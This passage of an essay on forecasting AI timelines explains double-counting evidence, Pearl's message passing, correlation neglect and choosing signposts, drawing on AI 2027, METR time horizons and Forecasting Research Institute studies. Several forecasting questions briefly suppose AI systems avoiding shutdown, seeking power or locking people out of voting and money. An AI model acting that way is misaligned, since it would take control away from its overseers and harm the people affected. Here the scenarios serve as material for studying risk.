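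Other scorecards have the same problem. In 2025, *Checking in on AI-2027* called the scenario's predictions for the middle of that year "substantially vindicated" and estimated that progress was about one month behind the scenario. In the scorecard for Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, two of the three predictions that are on track concern investment and growth in computing power, so a single boom could explain both.

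### Supporting a premise with its own consequences

Double counting is possible even with a single observation. When revenue passes the set level, the forecaster raises K from 30% to 41%, and Jeffrey's rule then raises S from 18.5% to 23%. A month later, the forecaster notices that superintelligence by 2030 looks more likely than it used to. They remember that S would be strong evidence for K, so they raise K again. If they give this step the same weight as the revenue figures, they multiply the odds by 1.6 a second time:

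3 × 1.6 × 1.6 : 7 = 7.68 : 7

The probability of K is now 52%, the same as if the forecaster had seen two independent observations, although there has been no news since the revenue figures. Repeating the same steps twice more raises it to 64%, then 74%.

A milder version still goes wrong. The rise in S from 18.5% to 23% multiplies the odds of S by about 1.34. New evidence that favoured S by that much would favour K by

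(0.5 × 1.34 + 0.5) / (0.05 × 1.34 + 0.95) ≈ 1.15

so the forecaster would move K from 41% to 44%. The extra three points have no evidence behind them.

It is easy to count the same evidence twice over several months of reading, though few people would do so when writing out an argument. A ministry might set up an office for superintelligence because officials found a scenario convincing. If the scenario's readers then take the new office as a sign that superintelligence is close, they are partly treating the scenario as evidence for itself.

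The circle is a mistake because K *screens off* R from S, meaning that once we know whether K is true, R gives no further information about S. In the small forecast, S is true in 120 of the 240 futures with K and strong revenue, and in 30 of the 60 futures with K and weak revenue, which is half in both cases. Revenue therefore changed the probability of S only by changing the probability of K, so the higher probability of S adds no evidence about K beyond the revenue itself.

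Screening off can fail. For example, strong revenue might pay for chips that shorten the step from automated coding to superintelligence. Among the futures where K is true, S might then be true in 132 of the 240 with strong revenue (55%) and 18 of the 60 without it (30%), so someone already certain of K would still learn something about S from the revenue figures. But using the rise in S to raise the probability of K again would be just as wrong, because that rise would still come from revenue we had already counted.

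### Pearl's message passing

In the 1980s the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed a method for updating a network of claims without this error, which he described in *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems* (1988). A line joins any two claims that depend on each other directly, so here R is joined to K, and K to S. Evidence passes along the lines as messages, each a pair of numbers. The message from K to S combines K's starting probability with all the evidence that has reached K from elsewhere, but leaves out whatever came from S.

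The message from R to K is the pair 0.8 and 0.5, the probabilities of strong revenue if K is true and if K is false. Multiplying these by the starting probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7 gives 0.24 and 0.35, which makes K 41% likely. Passing this update on to S raises the probability of S to 23%. Since nobody has observed anything about S directly, the message from S back to K is the pair 1 and 1, which leaves K at 41%.

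Now suppose a new test of AI research ability gives a result that is twice as likely if S is true as if S is false, and that bears on K only through S. The message from S to K is then

0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5 if K is true

0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.05 if K is false

This has a likelihood ratio of about 1.43, so the probability of K rises from 41% to 49%. The test is new evidence, so the reasoning is not circular this time.

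To update S, we combine the test with the message from K, which is still based on K's earlier probability of 41%. This raises S from 23% to 38%. If we used K's new probability of 49% instead, S would rise to 43%, because we would count the test twice, once directly and once through K. We prevent this by leaving the recipient's own contribution out of the message.

In the August update, Brendan Halstead reasoned backwards from a later step in his team's forecast, good research judgement, to an earlier one, automated coding. According to AI Futures Project, preliminary tests suggested that the model Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at judging which research to pursue, at least on tasks with checkable answers. Halstead took this as a sign that human-level coding might be nearer too. This inference was legitimate because the test measured research judgement directly, so the result could be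 new evidence about coding.

Pearl's method gives exact answers only in a network without loops, where a single path connects any two claims. If revenue also affects S by paying for chips, then R, K and S form a triangle, and the revenue figures can be counted twice in the probability of K, once directly and once through S. One way to prevent this is to merge R and K into a single item with four possible states. Counting futures also avoids the double counting, since each future appears in the table only once.

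### Forecasters who rely on the same data

Suppose three forecasters each give K a 30% chance, then read the same revenue report and move to 41%, which multiplies the odds by about 1.6. A reader who also starts at 30% and treats their updates as independent evidence applies that factor three times and arrives at 64%. If the forecasters know nothing beyond that report, the reader should be at 41% too.

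METR's time horizons are a common source of double-counted evidence. In April 2026, they were the main reason the AI 2027 team moved its dates earlier. *AI 2027 Tracker* cites that revision and also uses METR's data to judge the scenario's predictions. Much of the support for earlier dates from METR, the team and the tracker therefore comes from one set of tasks, though a reader might count it as three separate pieces of evidence.

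The tracker also describes its overall result as in line with the team's February grading. But that grading is one of the tracker's reference points for whether a prediction is on track, so some agreement was inevitable.

In August, Kokotajlo was struck that his team's three methods of estimating when the automated coder will arrive had given almost the same answer "independently". The methods use different measurements (time horizons, the speed-up of programmers and revenue), and each has its own problems. For instance, nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder would need, but this doesn't affect the revenue method. If it had made the horizon estimate badly wrong, the three dates would probably have disagreed, so their agreement is some evidence that the estimate isn't badly wrong for this reason.

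However, all three methods feed into one model. Each estimates how capable an AI must be to automate coding, and the model then uses the same forecasts of computing power, staff and algorithms to estimate when AI will reach that level. If those forecasts are wrong, all three dates shift in the same direction. Halstead noted that some of these inputs were rough and hadn't been updated since December.

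The same people also chose the parameters for each method. AI Futures Project admits they could have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, although they tried not to look at the results first. Lifland had seen the results of a simplified version of the programmer method before he set his own numbers for it. Kokotajlo lengthened his estimate of one doubling time partly out of deference to Lifland and another researcher, so agreement between him and Lifland on that number would be weaker evidence than it seems.

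Combining such methods helps less when they share more of their error. Suppose each date is typically off by two years because of the shared forecasts and by another two because of problems specific to the method. The squares of independent errors add, so a single date is typically off by √(2² + 2²), or 2.8 years. Averaging dates from three methods reduces only the method-specific error, to 2/√3 years, so the total error falls to 2.3 years. It would fall to 1.6 years if the methods shared no error. Adding more methods can't bring the total error below two years unless some of them avoid the shared forecasts.

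*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) separates two losses in a similar problem, where a person combines their own judgement with an AI's. Overlapping information makes the second opinion less valuable, even to someone who combines the two perfectly. Someone who wrongly treats the two opinions as independent suffers a further loss from double counting. In the example with dates, a careful forecaster can't reduce the error from 2.3 years to 1.6, but can avoid believing that it is only 1.6.

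Forecasters with a similar outlook may also make similar mistakes. Epoch AI describes the survey of forecasts for 2025 as tracking something like an "AI 2027 worldview". The respondents' predictions for SWE-bench Verified were close to the AI 2027 scenario's, which would have seemed reassuring at the time, but both were too high.

Agreement between forecasters is still additional evidence when they have information of their own, or when they check each other's work instead of only citing it. titotal and Peter Johnson examined the model the AI 2027 team used and found errors in it. If they had found none, their agreement would have been substantial evidence for the model, even without new data about AI. A prediction of fast progress is also stronger evidence when it comes from a forecaster who rarely expects it than from one who always does.

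Discussion can improve forecasts while making agreement less informative. In the comments on Lifland and colleagues' update, a reader pointed out that Kokotajlo's and Lifland's dates weren't getting closer, and a reply proposed more discussion within the team. Another commenter preferred a variety of views without pressure to conform. If Kokotajlo and Lifland settle on the same year after talking it through, that year may be a better estimate than either had before, but we shouldn't count it as two independent forecasts.

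### Experiments on correlation neglect

Economists use the term "correlation neglect" for the failure to correct for shared sources. *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (Enke and Zimmermann, 2019) tested whether people make this mistake even when they know exactly how the information overlaps. The 234 participants, mostly students in Bonn, estimated the number of items in an imaginary container and earned more for accurate answers.

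In one task, four computers produced equally reliable estimates of 12, 9, 10 and 0. Some participants saw these four numbers, and their best answer was the average, 7.75. Others saw the first computer's 12 and three messages, each the average of 12 and one of the other numbers: 10.5, 11 and 6. They had the same information, because they could double each message and subtract 12 to recover the original number. If they just averaged what they saw, they got about 9.9, because this gave the first computer's estimate a weight of 62.5% instead of 25%.

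The median answer in this task was 8 among people who saw the original numbers and 9.1 among those who saw the messages. Answers differed significantly in the expected direction in nine of the ten tasks. The mistake cost people almost half of what they would typically have earned for accuracy. Tripling the payments made them think longer but didn't reduce the error.

Enke and Zimmermann measured neglect on a scale from 0, for someone who corrects fully, to 1, for someone who takes the messages at face value. Most people were close to one end or the other. The table gives the medians from their appendix for some versions of the experiment.

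| What participants saw | Median neglect |
|---|---|
| Four original numbers | 0.05 |
| Overlapping messages | 0.68 |
| Overlapping messages, triple payments | 0.65 |
| Overlapping messages, free choice of when to start | 0.24 |
| Two computers and one overlapping message | 0.00 |
| Two computers and three overlapping messages | 0.25 |

The effect varies in size and disappeared in the simplest version of the experiment. Adding more messages brought some of it back, although the arithmetic was no harder. In another version, the same people worked with both original numbers and overlapping messages, and the vast majority answered correctly. Most participants could therefore do the arithmetic, but many didn't notice that they needed to.

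Experience may not teach people to notice double-counting. The true number in the example was 10, so the people who double-counted were closer to it by luck. Similarly, a forecaster who counts an investment boom five times and becomes 82% sure of K may be right about K, and then have little reason to look for a mistake.

People can also overcorrect for overlap between pieces of evidence. In *Belief Formation Under Signal Correlation*, Hossain and Okui (2019) found that people gave too much weight to moderately or strongly correlated information but too little to weakly correlated information. Dismissing a new measurement because it overlaps slightly with an old one would likewise give it too little weight.

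AI forecasters have more than the five minutes the students had, but their task is harder in one respect because nobody gives them a diagram of who got what from whom. They often have to trace a claim back through several posts to find where it started.

### A check for each new item

Before adding a new item to the evidence, a forecaster can ask what its likelihood ratio is once the earlier items are taken as known:

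Pr(new item given K and the earlier items) / Pr(new item given not K and the earlier items)

This is the ratio to multiply by. It was 1.06 for data-centre spending once we knew about revenue. If we had learned about the spending first, the ratio for revenue would have been 1.06, and the two together would still have multiplied the odds by about 1.69. If S rose only because of K, the ratio is 1, because anyone who knew the earlier evidence could have calculated the rise in advance.

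In his August forecast, Kokotajlo considered a further source of evidence after the three methods, the grading of *AI 2027*. A pace of 75% would put the automated coder in mid-2027 and a pace of 60% in early 2028, which he called another interesting convergence with the other methods. But those methods already draw on time horizons, the speed-up of programmers and revenue, and the grading is partly based on the same things. It adds mainly computing power, company valuations and a different way of turning the measurements into a date. The closest match, early 2028, also requires a pace of 60%, below the 70 to 90% that the team had just measured. Kokotajlo moved his date only one month earlier because of the grading, which seems right given how much it repeats the evidence he had already used.

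## Choosing early observations that test the premise

Forecasters can test a premise by choosing signposts, which are observations picked in advance because they would show whether the premise is holding. In RAND's Assumption-Based Planning, planners use signposts to detect when one of their assumptions is failing. Forecasters who instead wait for whatever evidence turns up will mostly get more revenue figures and test scores, which partly repeat what they already know.

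A good signpost resolves early enough to act on and has a clear definition. It is also much more likely if the premise is true than if it is false. The small forecast needs one more claim:

- **U**: a controlled study shows by the end of 2027 that AI doubles the speed of AI research.

Suppose U has a 70% probability if K is true and a 10% probability if K is false. It then happens in 210 of the 300 futures where K is true and in 70 of the 700 where K is false, so its overall probability is 28%. If U happens, the probability of K rises from 30% to 75%. If U doesn't happen, the probability of K falls to 12.5%.

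### Measuring how much a signpost can tell us

To compare U with R, the claim about revenue, we can work out how far each would move K on average:

U: 0.28 × 0.45 + 0.72 × 0.175 ≈ 0.25

R: 0.59 × 0.107 + 0.41 × 0.154 ≈ 0.13

A forecaster should expect U to move K about twice as far as R. The same numbers come from a shorter formula:

average shift = 2 × Pr(K) × Pr(not K) × (Pr(signpost given K) − Pr(signpost given not K))

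The difference in the last bracket is 0.6 for U and 0.3 for R. A high likelihood ratio isn't enough if this difference is small. For example, an event with a 5% chance if K is true and a 0.1% chance if K is false has a likelihood ratio of 50, and seeing it would raise the probability of K to 96%. But the event is very unlikely to happen, so its average shift is only 0.02.

Researchers also often use entropy to measure how uncertain someone is. The entropy of a probability p is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p), which is highest at 50% and zero when the answer is certain. We can calculate what share of that uncertainty a signpost would remove on average. The table adds an invented signpost that can't happen unless K is true.

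| By the end of 2027 | If K is true | If K is false | Average shift in K | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue passes the level (R) | 0.8 | 0.5 | 13 points | 7% |
| Study shows doubled speed (U) | 0.7 | 0.1 | 25 points | 30% |
| A company proves that AI does all its coding | 0.2 | 0 | 8 points | 13% |

On average, the last signpost moves K less than revenue does, but it removes almost twice as much uncertainty because it settles the question whenever it happens. Both measures are reasonable, but the choice between them can change which questions are listed as "most informative".

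The definition also affects what we can learn from a signpost. U fails if a study finds a small effect, but also if nobody runs a study. Suppose there is no study in 60 of the 90 futures with K but without U, and in 280 of the 630 futures with neither. Then the probability of K should fall to 8% after a disappointing study but only to 18% if there was no study. A forecaster who chose U would benefit from finding out whether anyone plans to run one. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) covers a similar problem in its checklist for automatically written questions, which counts against a question if the event could happen without anyone reporting it before the deadline.

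### Asking experts for signposts

The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to find early indicators for a much more distant claim, that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) counts the claim as true if the human population falls below 5,000 and AI is a proximate cause.

The researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI or existential risk and three superforecasters, for about an hour each. Interviewees gave their own probability of extinction, then suggested events that might happen by 2030, had at least a 10% chance, and would greatly raise that probability. They chose the best event, estimated the probability of extinction if it happened, and did the same for two later dates, usually 2050 and 2070. The result is a conditional tree, a diagram in which each event changes the probability of what comes after it. The researchers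 offered $1,000 to anyone whose idea led to one of the best questions.

The ideas were too vague to settle, so a separate team turned them into 75 precise questions. For example, one expert imagined AI locking many people out of some important part of life. The team turned this into a question about whether, by 2030, AI systems will have done at least one of several things, such as stopping 5% of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election.

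Eight superforecasters, who all put extinction below 1%, spent about a minute screening each question, then around 20 minutes on each one that remained. Eleven experts who were more worried about AI answered random selections of the questions, so each question got only four to six expert answers. On average, the superforecasters gave extinction a probability of 0.25% and the experts 17%. The table shows how much of their uncertainty the answers to some of the questions would remove.

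| Question | Deadline | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over a million people and the world's response doesn't reduce the risk | 2050 | 6.3% | Not asked |
| AI locks many people out of money, voting, travel or the internet | 2030 | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years | 2030 | 1.7% | 0.6% |
| Developers shut down an expensive AI that seeks power | 2050 | 1.6% | 3.0% |
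| High spending on AI, with alignment very hard and little political attention to safety | 2070 | 0.5% | 10.2% |
| No aligned AGI exists | 2070 | 0.4% | 14.7% |

McCaslin and colleagues also asked the superforecasters about ten popular AI questions from forecasting websites. Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as those from the websites. But the interview questions had an advantage, because most had already done well in a screening that used the same eight people. The websites' users choose questions that interest them and aren't looking for signs that extinction is more or less likely.

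The ranking is also fragile. One superforecaster gave the event in the lockout question only a 0.5% chance but would have raised their forecast of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened, so the question removes 25% of that person's uncertainty. Without this answer, the group's average reduction in uncertainty would be about 0.5% instead of 3.6%. None of the differences between individual questions was statistically significant, and McCaslin and colleagues warned readers not to put much weight on the ratings.

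One finding about the experts looks more reliable because it didn't depend on any single question or person. The questions for 2050 and 2070 removed 5.9% of the experts' uncertainty on average, compared with 0.6% for the 2030 questions. Later events are closer to the outcome, so they are more informative about it. But someone who has to decide on AI policy this decade can't wait until 2070 to learn whether aligned AGI exists, and may have to rely on a weaker indicator.

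### How much of a disagreement a near-term question can settle

A good signpost can also narrow disagreements. In April and May 2023 the institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical, most of them superforecasters (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*). Over eight weeks, the participants read, argued and looked for questions resolving by 2030 that would change their minds about the risk of an existential catastrophe by 2100. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the typical concerned participant.

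The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many participants said their changes had nothing to do with the arguments. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates did so because politicians and the public were paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

The best question for narrowing the gap was whether tests by METR, then called ARC Evals, would find dangerous autonomous abilities in AI before 2030, such as avoiding shutdown. The median pair of opponents were 22.7 percentage points apart, and learning the answer would narrow their gap to about 21.5 points on average, or by about 5%.

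That may be due more to the nature of the disagreement than to the question. The two groups differed over how long AI would take to far surpass humans, how often AIs would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. Most of these differences won't be settled by 2030. The groups gave fairly similar medians, 30% and 40%, for the chance that AI will cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. One test result in the 2020s gives sceptics who expect the danger to come slowly no reason to become much more worried about 2100.

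It also mattered a lot to both groups whether their peers would change their minds. This is a poor signpost for anyone who wants new evidence, because the peers will probably be reacting to the same events.

Most questions from both studies have deadlines in 2030 or later, so we don't yet know whether people will update as they said they would. McCaslin and colleagues suggested asking the participants again once the 2030 questions resolve.

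*CruxBench* (2026), a newer study by Dai, Piao and colleagues with researchers from the same institute, measures real changes of opinion instead. The researchers asked eight AI models to write a smaller question for each of 293 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. Each smaller question had to resolve within a given 30-day period and shed light on the main one. The researchers then compared the market's average price in the 24 hours before the smaller question resolved with the average in the 24 hours after.

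More capable models wrote more informative questions, but even the best three, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.4, did only slightly better than a baseline that used random times. Prices move for many reasons, and traders may have guessed the answer before it became official, which would hide some of a good question's value. Still, the result suggests that it is harder to find a signpost than a question that sounds relevant.

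### Why one result moves two people differently

The best signpost for one person can be useless for another, even if they give the premise the same probability. Epoch AI's review of forecasts for 2025 points out that people can have long timelines because they expect AI to improve slowly on benchmarks, or because they expect rapid improvement but think benchmarks are a poor guide to whether AI can replace human workers. The review describes this as a crucial difference between Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize who has argued that AGI is decades away.

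Suppose Clara and Dev both give K a 10% chance. Clara expects slow progress on benchmarks unless K is true, while Dev expects high scores either way. The table shows what each should think after an AI does or doesn't score 90% on a hard new coding test by the end of 2027.

| | Clara | Dev |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of 90% if K is true | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Chance of 90% if K is false | 0.20 | 0.85 |
| K after a score of 90% | 33% | 11% |
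| K after a lower score | 1.4% | 3.6% |

If the AI scores 90%, Clara may think Dev is stubborn, but he told her in advance that he expected that score. A signpost that both accept would be more useful. If they agree on the 0.7 and 0.1 for U, a study showing that research speed doubled should move both to 44%.

The results for 2025 fit this explanation. Benchmark forecasts were fairly accurate. On FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, the median forecast was 40% and the actual top score was 40.7%. According to Epoch AI, respondents who expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than the rest. The two groups were about equally accurate, so the results did little to show whose timelines were better.

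The same observation can even move people's forecasts in opposite directions. In *Conditional Trees*, the experts were more worried about extinction if there was no aligned AGI in 2070, but the superforecasters were less worried, perhaps because they took this to mean that there would be no AGI at all. A disaster caused by AI can also be both a sign of danger and a reason for governments to act. The experts would have nearly doubled their estimate of extinction risk if AI locked people out of money or voting. But the concerned group in the adversarial collaboration, which included many of the same people, would have lowered its estimate after a series of deadly AI incidents, mainly because it expected society to respond.

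These differences come partly from how people organise their thinking. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* describes someone who thinks in terms of how competent institutions are in general. Once that person has an answer about one crisis, a question about another adds little, whereas someone who judges each crisis separately needs both answers. The essay therefore suggests that people who disagree should forecast on each other's trees instead of all using the same one.

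### Milestones for powerful AI by early 2027

Anthropic said in March 2025 that it expected "powerful AI", meaning AI at least as capable as Nobel Prize winners in most fields, in late 2026 or early 2027. It gave few intermediate predictions that others could check. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written in late 2025 by a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tried to supply them and gave Anthropic's prediction only about a 6% chance of coming true.

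Redwood worked backwards from powerful AI in March 2027 to set the milestones, mostly by compressing the timeline of *AI 2027* to 60% of its length. The milestones are therefore Redwood's guess at what Anthropic should expect, not Anthropic's own predictions.

| Date | Speed-up of research engineers | Engineering tasks that AI usually completes |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 1.3 times | About an hour and a half |
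| March 2026 | 1.8 times | One day |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times | Two weeks |
| September 2026 | 5 times | Many months |
| December 2026 | – | Virtually all research engineering |

The author expected progress to be three or four times slower, so that December 2026 would look roughly like March 2026 in the table. The two forecasts soon differ widely, which makes these milestones good early tests. The AI Futures Project tracks some of the same measures, including time horizons and the speed of programmers, along with revenue, computing power and company valuations. Outsiders can follow most of its measures more easily, and the team uses them mainly to estimate when a takeoff will come. Redwood Research's milestones bear more directly on the disputed claim, but they concern work inside AI companies, which outsiders rarely see.

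The post suggested halving METR's time horizons so that outsiders could check the task lengths. METR's May 2026 update of *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. Half of that is at least a working day, which would meet the March milestone about nine months before the author expected. But METR said that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. The June milestone needs a horizon of about 160 hours, so this method can't be used to check whether AI reached it.

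The halving may also be too generous, because it was a guess based on earlier models. Given the short tasks that Naam found at OpenAI and Google, those companies probably did not meet the September milestone.

The evidence on speed-ups is similar. Kokotajlo estimated in August 2026 that AI doubles the speed of programmers at AI companies, which is past the March milestone but short of June's. The Redwood author had expected a speed-up of about 1.75 times by the end of the year. But Kokotajlo's figure is a judgement, and a controlled study would be much better evidence.

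Even a study of programmers would be a weaker signpost than U, because U covers AI research as a whole. Redwood Research estimated that making engineers ten times faster might speed up AI progress by only about 70%. By November, Lifland and colleagues had calculated a speed-up of that size at Anthropic. Unless Anthropic's engineers had become far faster than Kokotajlo thought in August, one of these estimates is wrong or AI is helping a lot with work other than engineering.

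Revenue is ahead of the author's forecast too. The post expected AI companies to earn about $100 billion a year by May 2027. According to Reuters in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026), Anthropic alone had passed $65 billion by the end of July. The *Business Times* reported in August that OpenAI had passed $40 billion. Even if those reports are accurate, early revenue does little to distinguish the sceptical forecast from Anthropic's, because the sceptical forecast also included the $100 billion figure.

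The author was sceptical of another common measure, the share of code that AI writes. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had predicted 90% by about September 2025. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) put Claude's share of the company's merged code at over 80% in May 2026. Taken at face value, that share is high, but the prediction missed its deadline. Anthropic's staff, however, reported being only 20 to 40% faster when AI was probably already writing most of the code. AI can write nearly all the code while people still do the slow parts of the work, so this signpost could be met in many futures without K.

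Redwood Research's author also said in advance how different results should change people's forecasts. If progress was faster than the author expected but slower than the milestones required, the author would expect powerful AI sooner, and Anthropic should probably expect it later. The evidence for 2026 roughly fits this case, so the two forecasts should have moved closer together.

### Problems with conditional questions

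Signposts depend on conditional forecasts, which are hard to check. If K never happens, nobody can score a forecaster's 50% probability of superintelligence given K. The 40% probability of a government takeover given both K and S can be tested in only 150 of the 1,000 futures. Dai and colleagues had a similar problem, since a market shows how opinion changed after the actual answer but not how it would have changed after the other one. They averaged over many questions, which can show whether a model usually writes informative questions but not whether any particular question was good.

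People also find it hard to imagine a condition fully. McCaslin and colleagues found that even their superforecasters often broke the conjunction rule at first, giving answers that implied an event and extinction together were more likely than extinction alone. The researchers asked people with inconsistent answers to revise them.

Such a contradiction can be useful. In an example from *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world*, someone starts with 10% for a claim, thinks through a related event and finds that the new estimates imply 13%. The essay treats the change as a sign that the event was worth thinking about. A forecaster who lowered the conditional estimates to fit the original 10% could lose what they had just learned. In *Conditional Trees*, two superforecasters roughly quadrupled their estimates of extinction risk between the main survey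 and a later exercise with detailed scenarios, though AI news in the months between may also have contributed.

We can check Redwood Research's forecast in the same way. The author would have raised the probability of powerful AI by early 2027 from 6% to perhaps 15% if the June milestone had come true. Suppose the author gave that milestone a 10% chance. Then only 1.5 of the 6 percentage points come from futures that reach the milestone, and the other 4.5 come from those that miss it but still get powerful AI within a year. A late breakthrough could make that possible, and the author thought such an early date would probably need a breakthrough. But a forecaster who sees this split might prefer to change one of the numbers.

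Finally, as in the example of the crash programme for K, a conditional forecast doesn't give the effect of causing or preventing the condition. McCaslin and colleagues didn't require the events in their trees to be causes of extinction. A law against letting AI freeze people's bank accounts might prevent one of their best warning signs, but it would do little about an AI that was dangerous for other reasons, and the government could no longer watch for that sign. The institute therefore studies policy in a separate stage of its research, asking forecasters directly how much each policy would reduce the risk.
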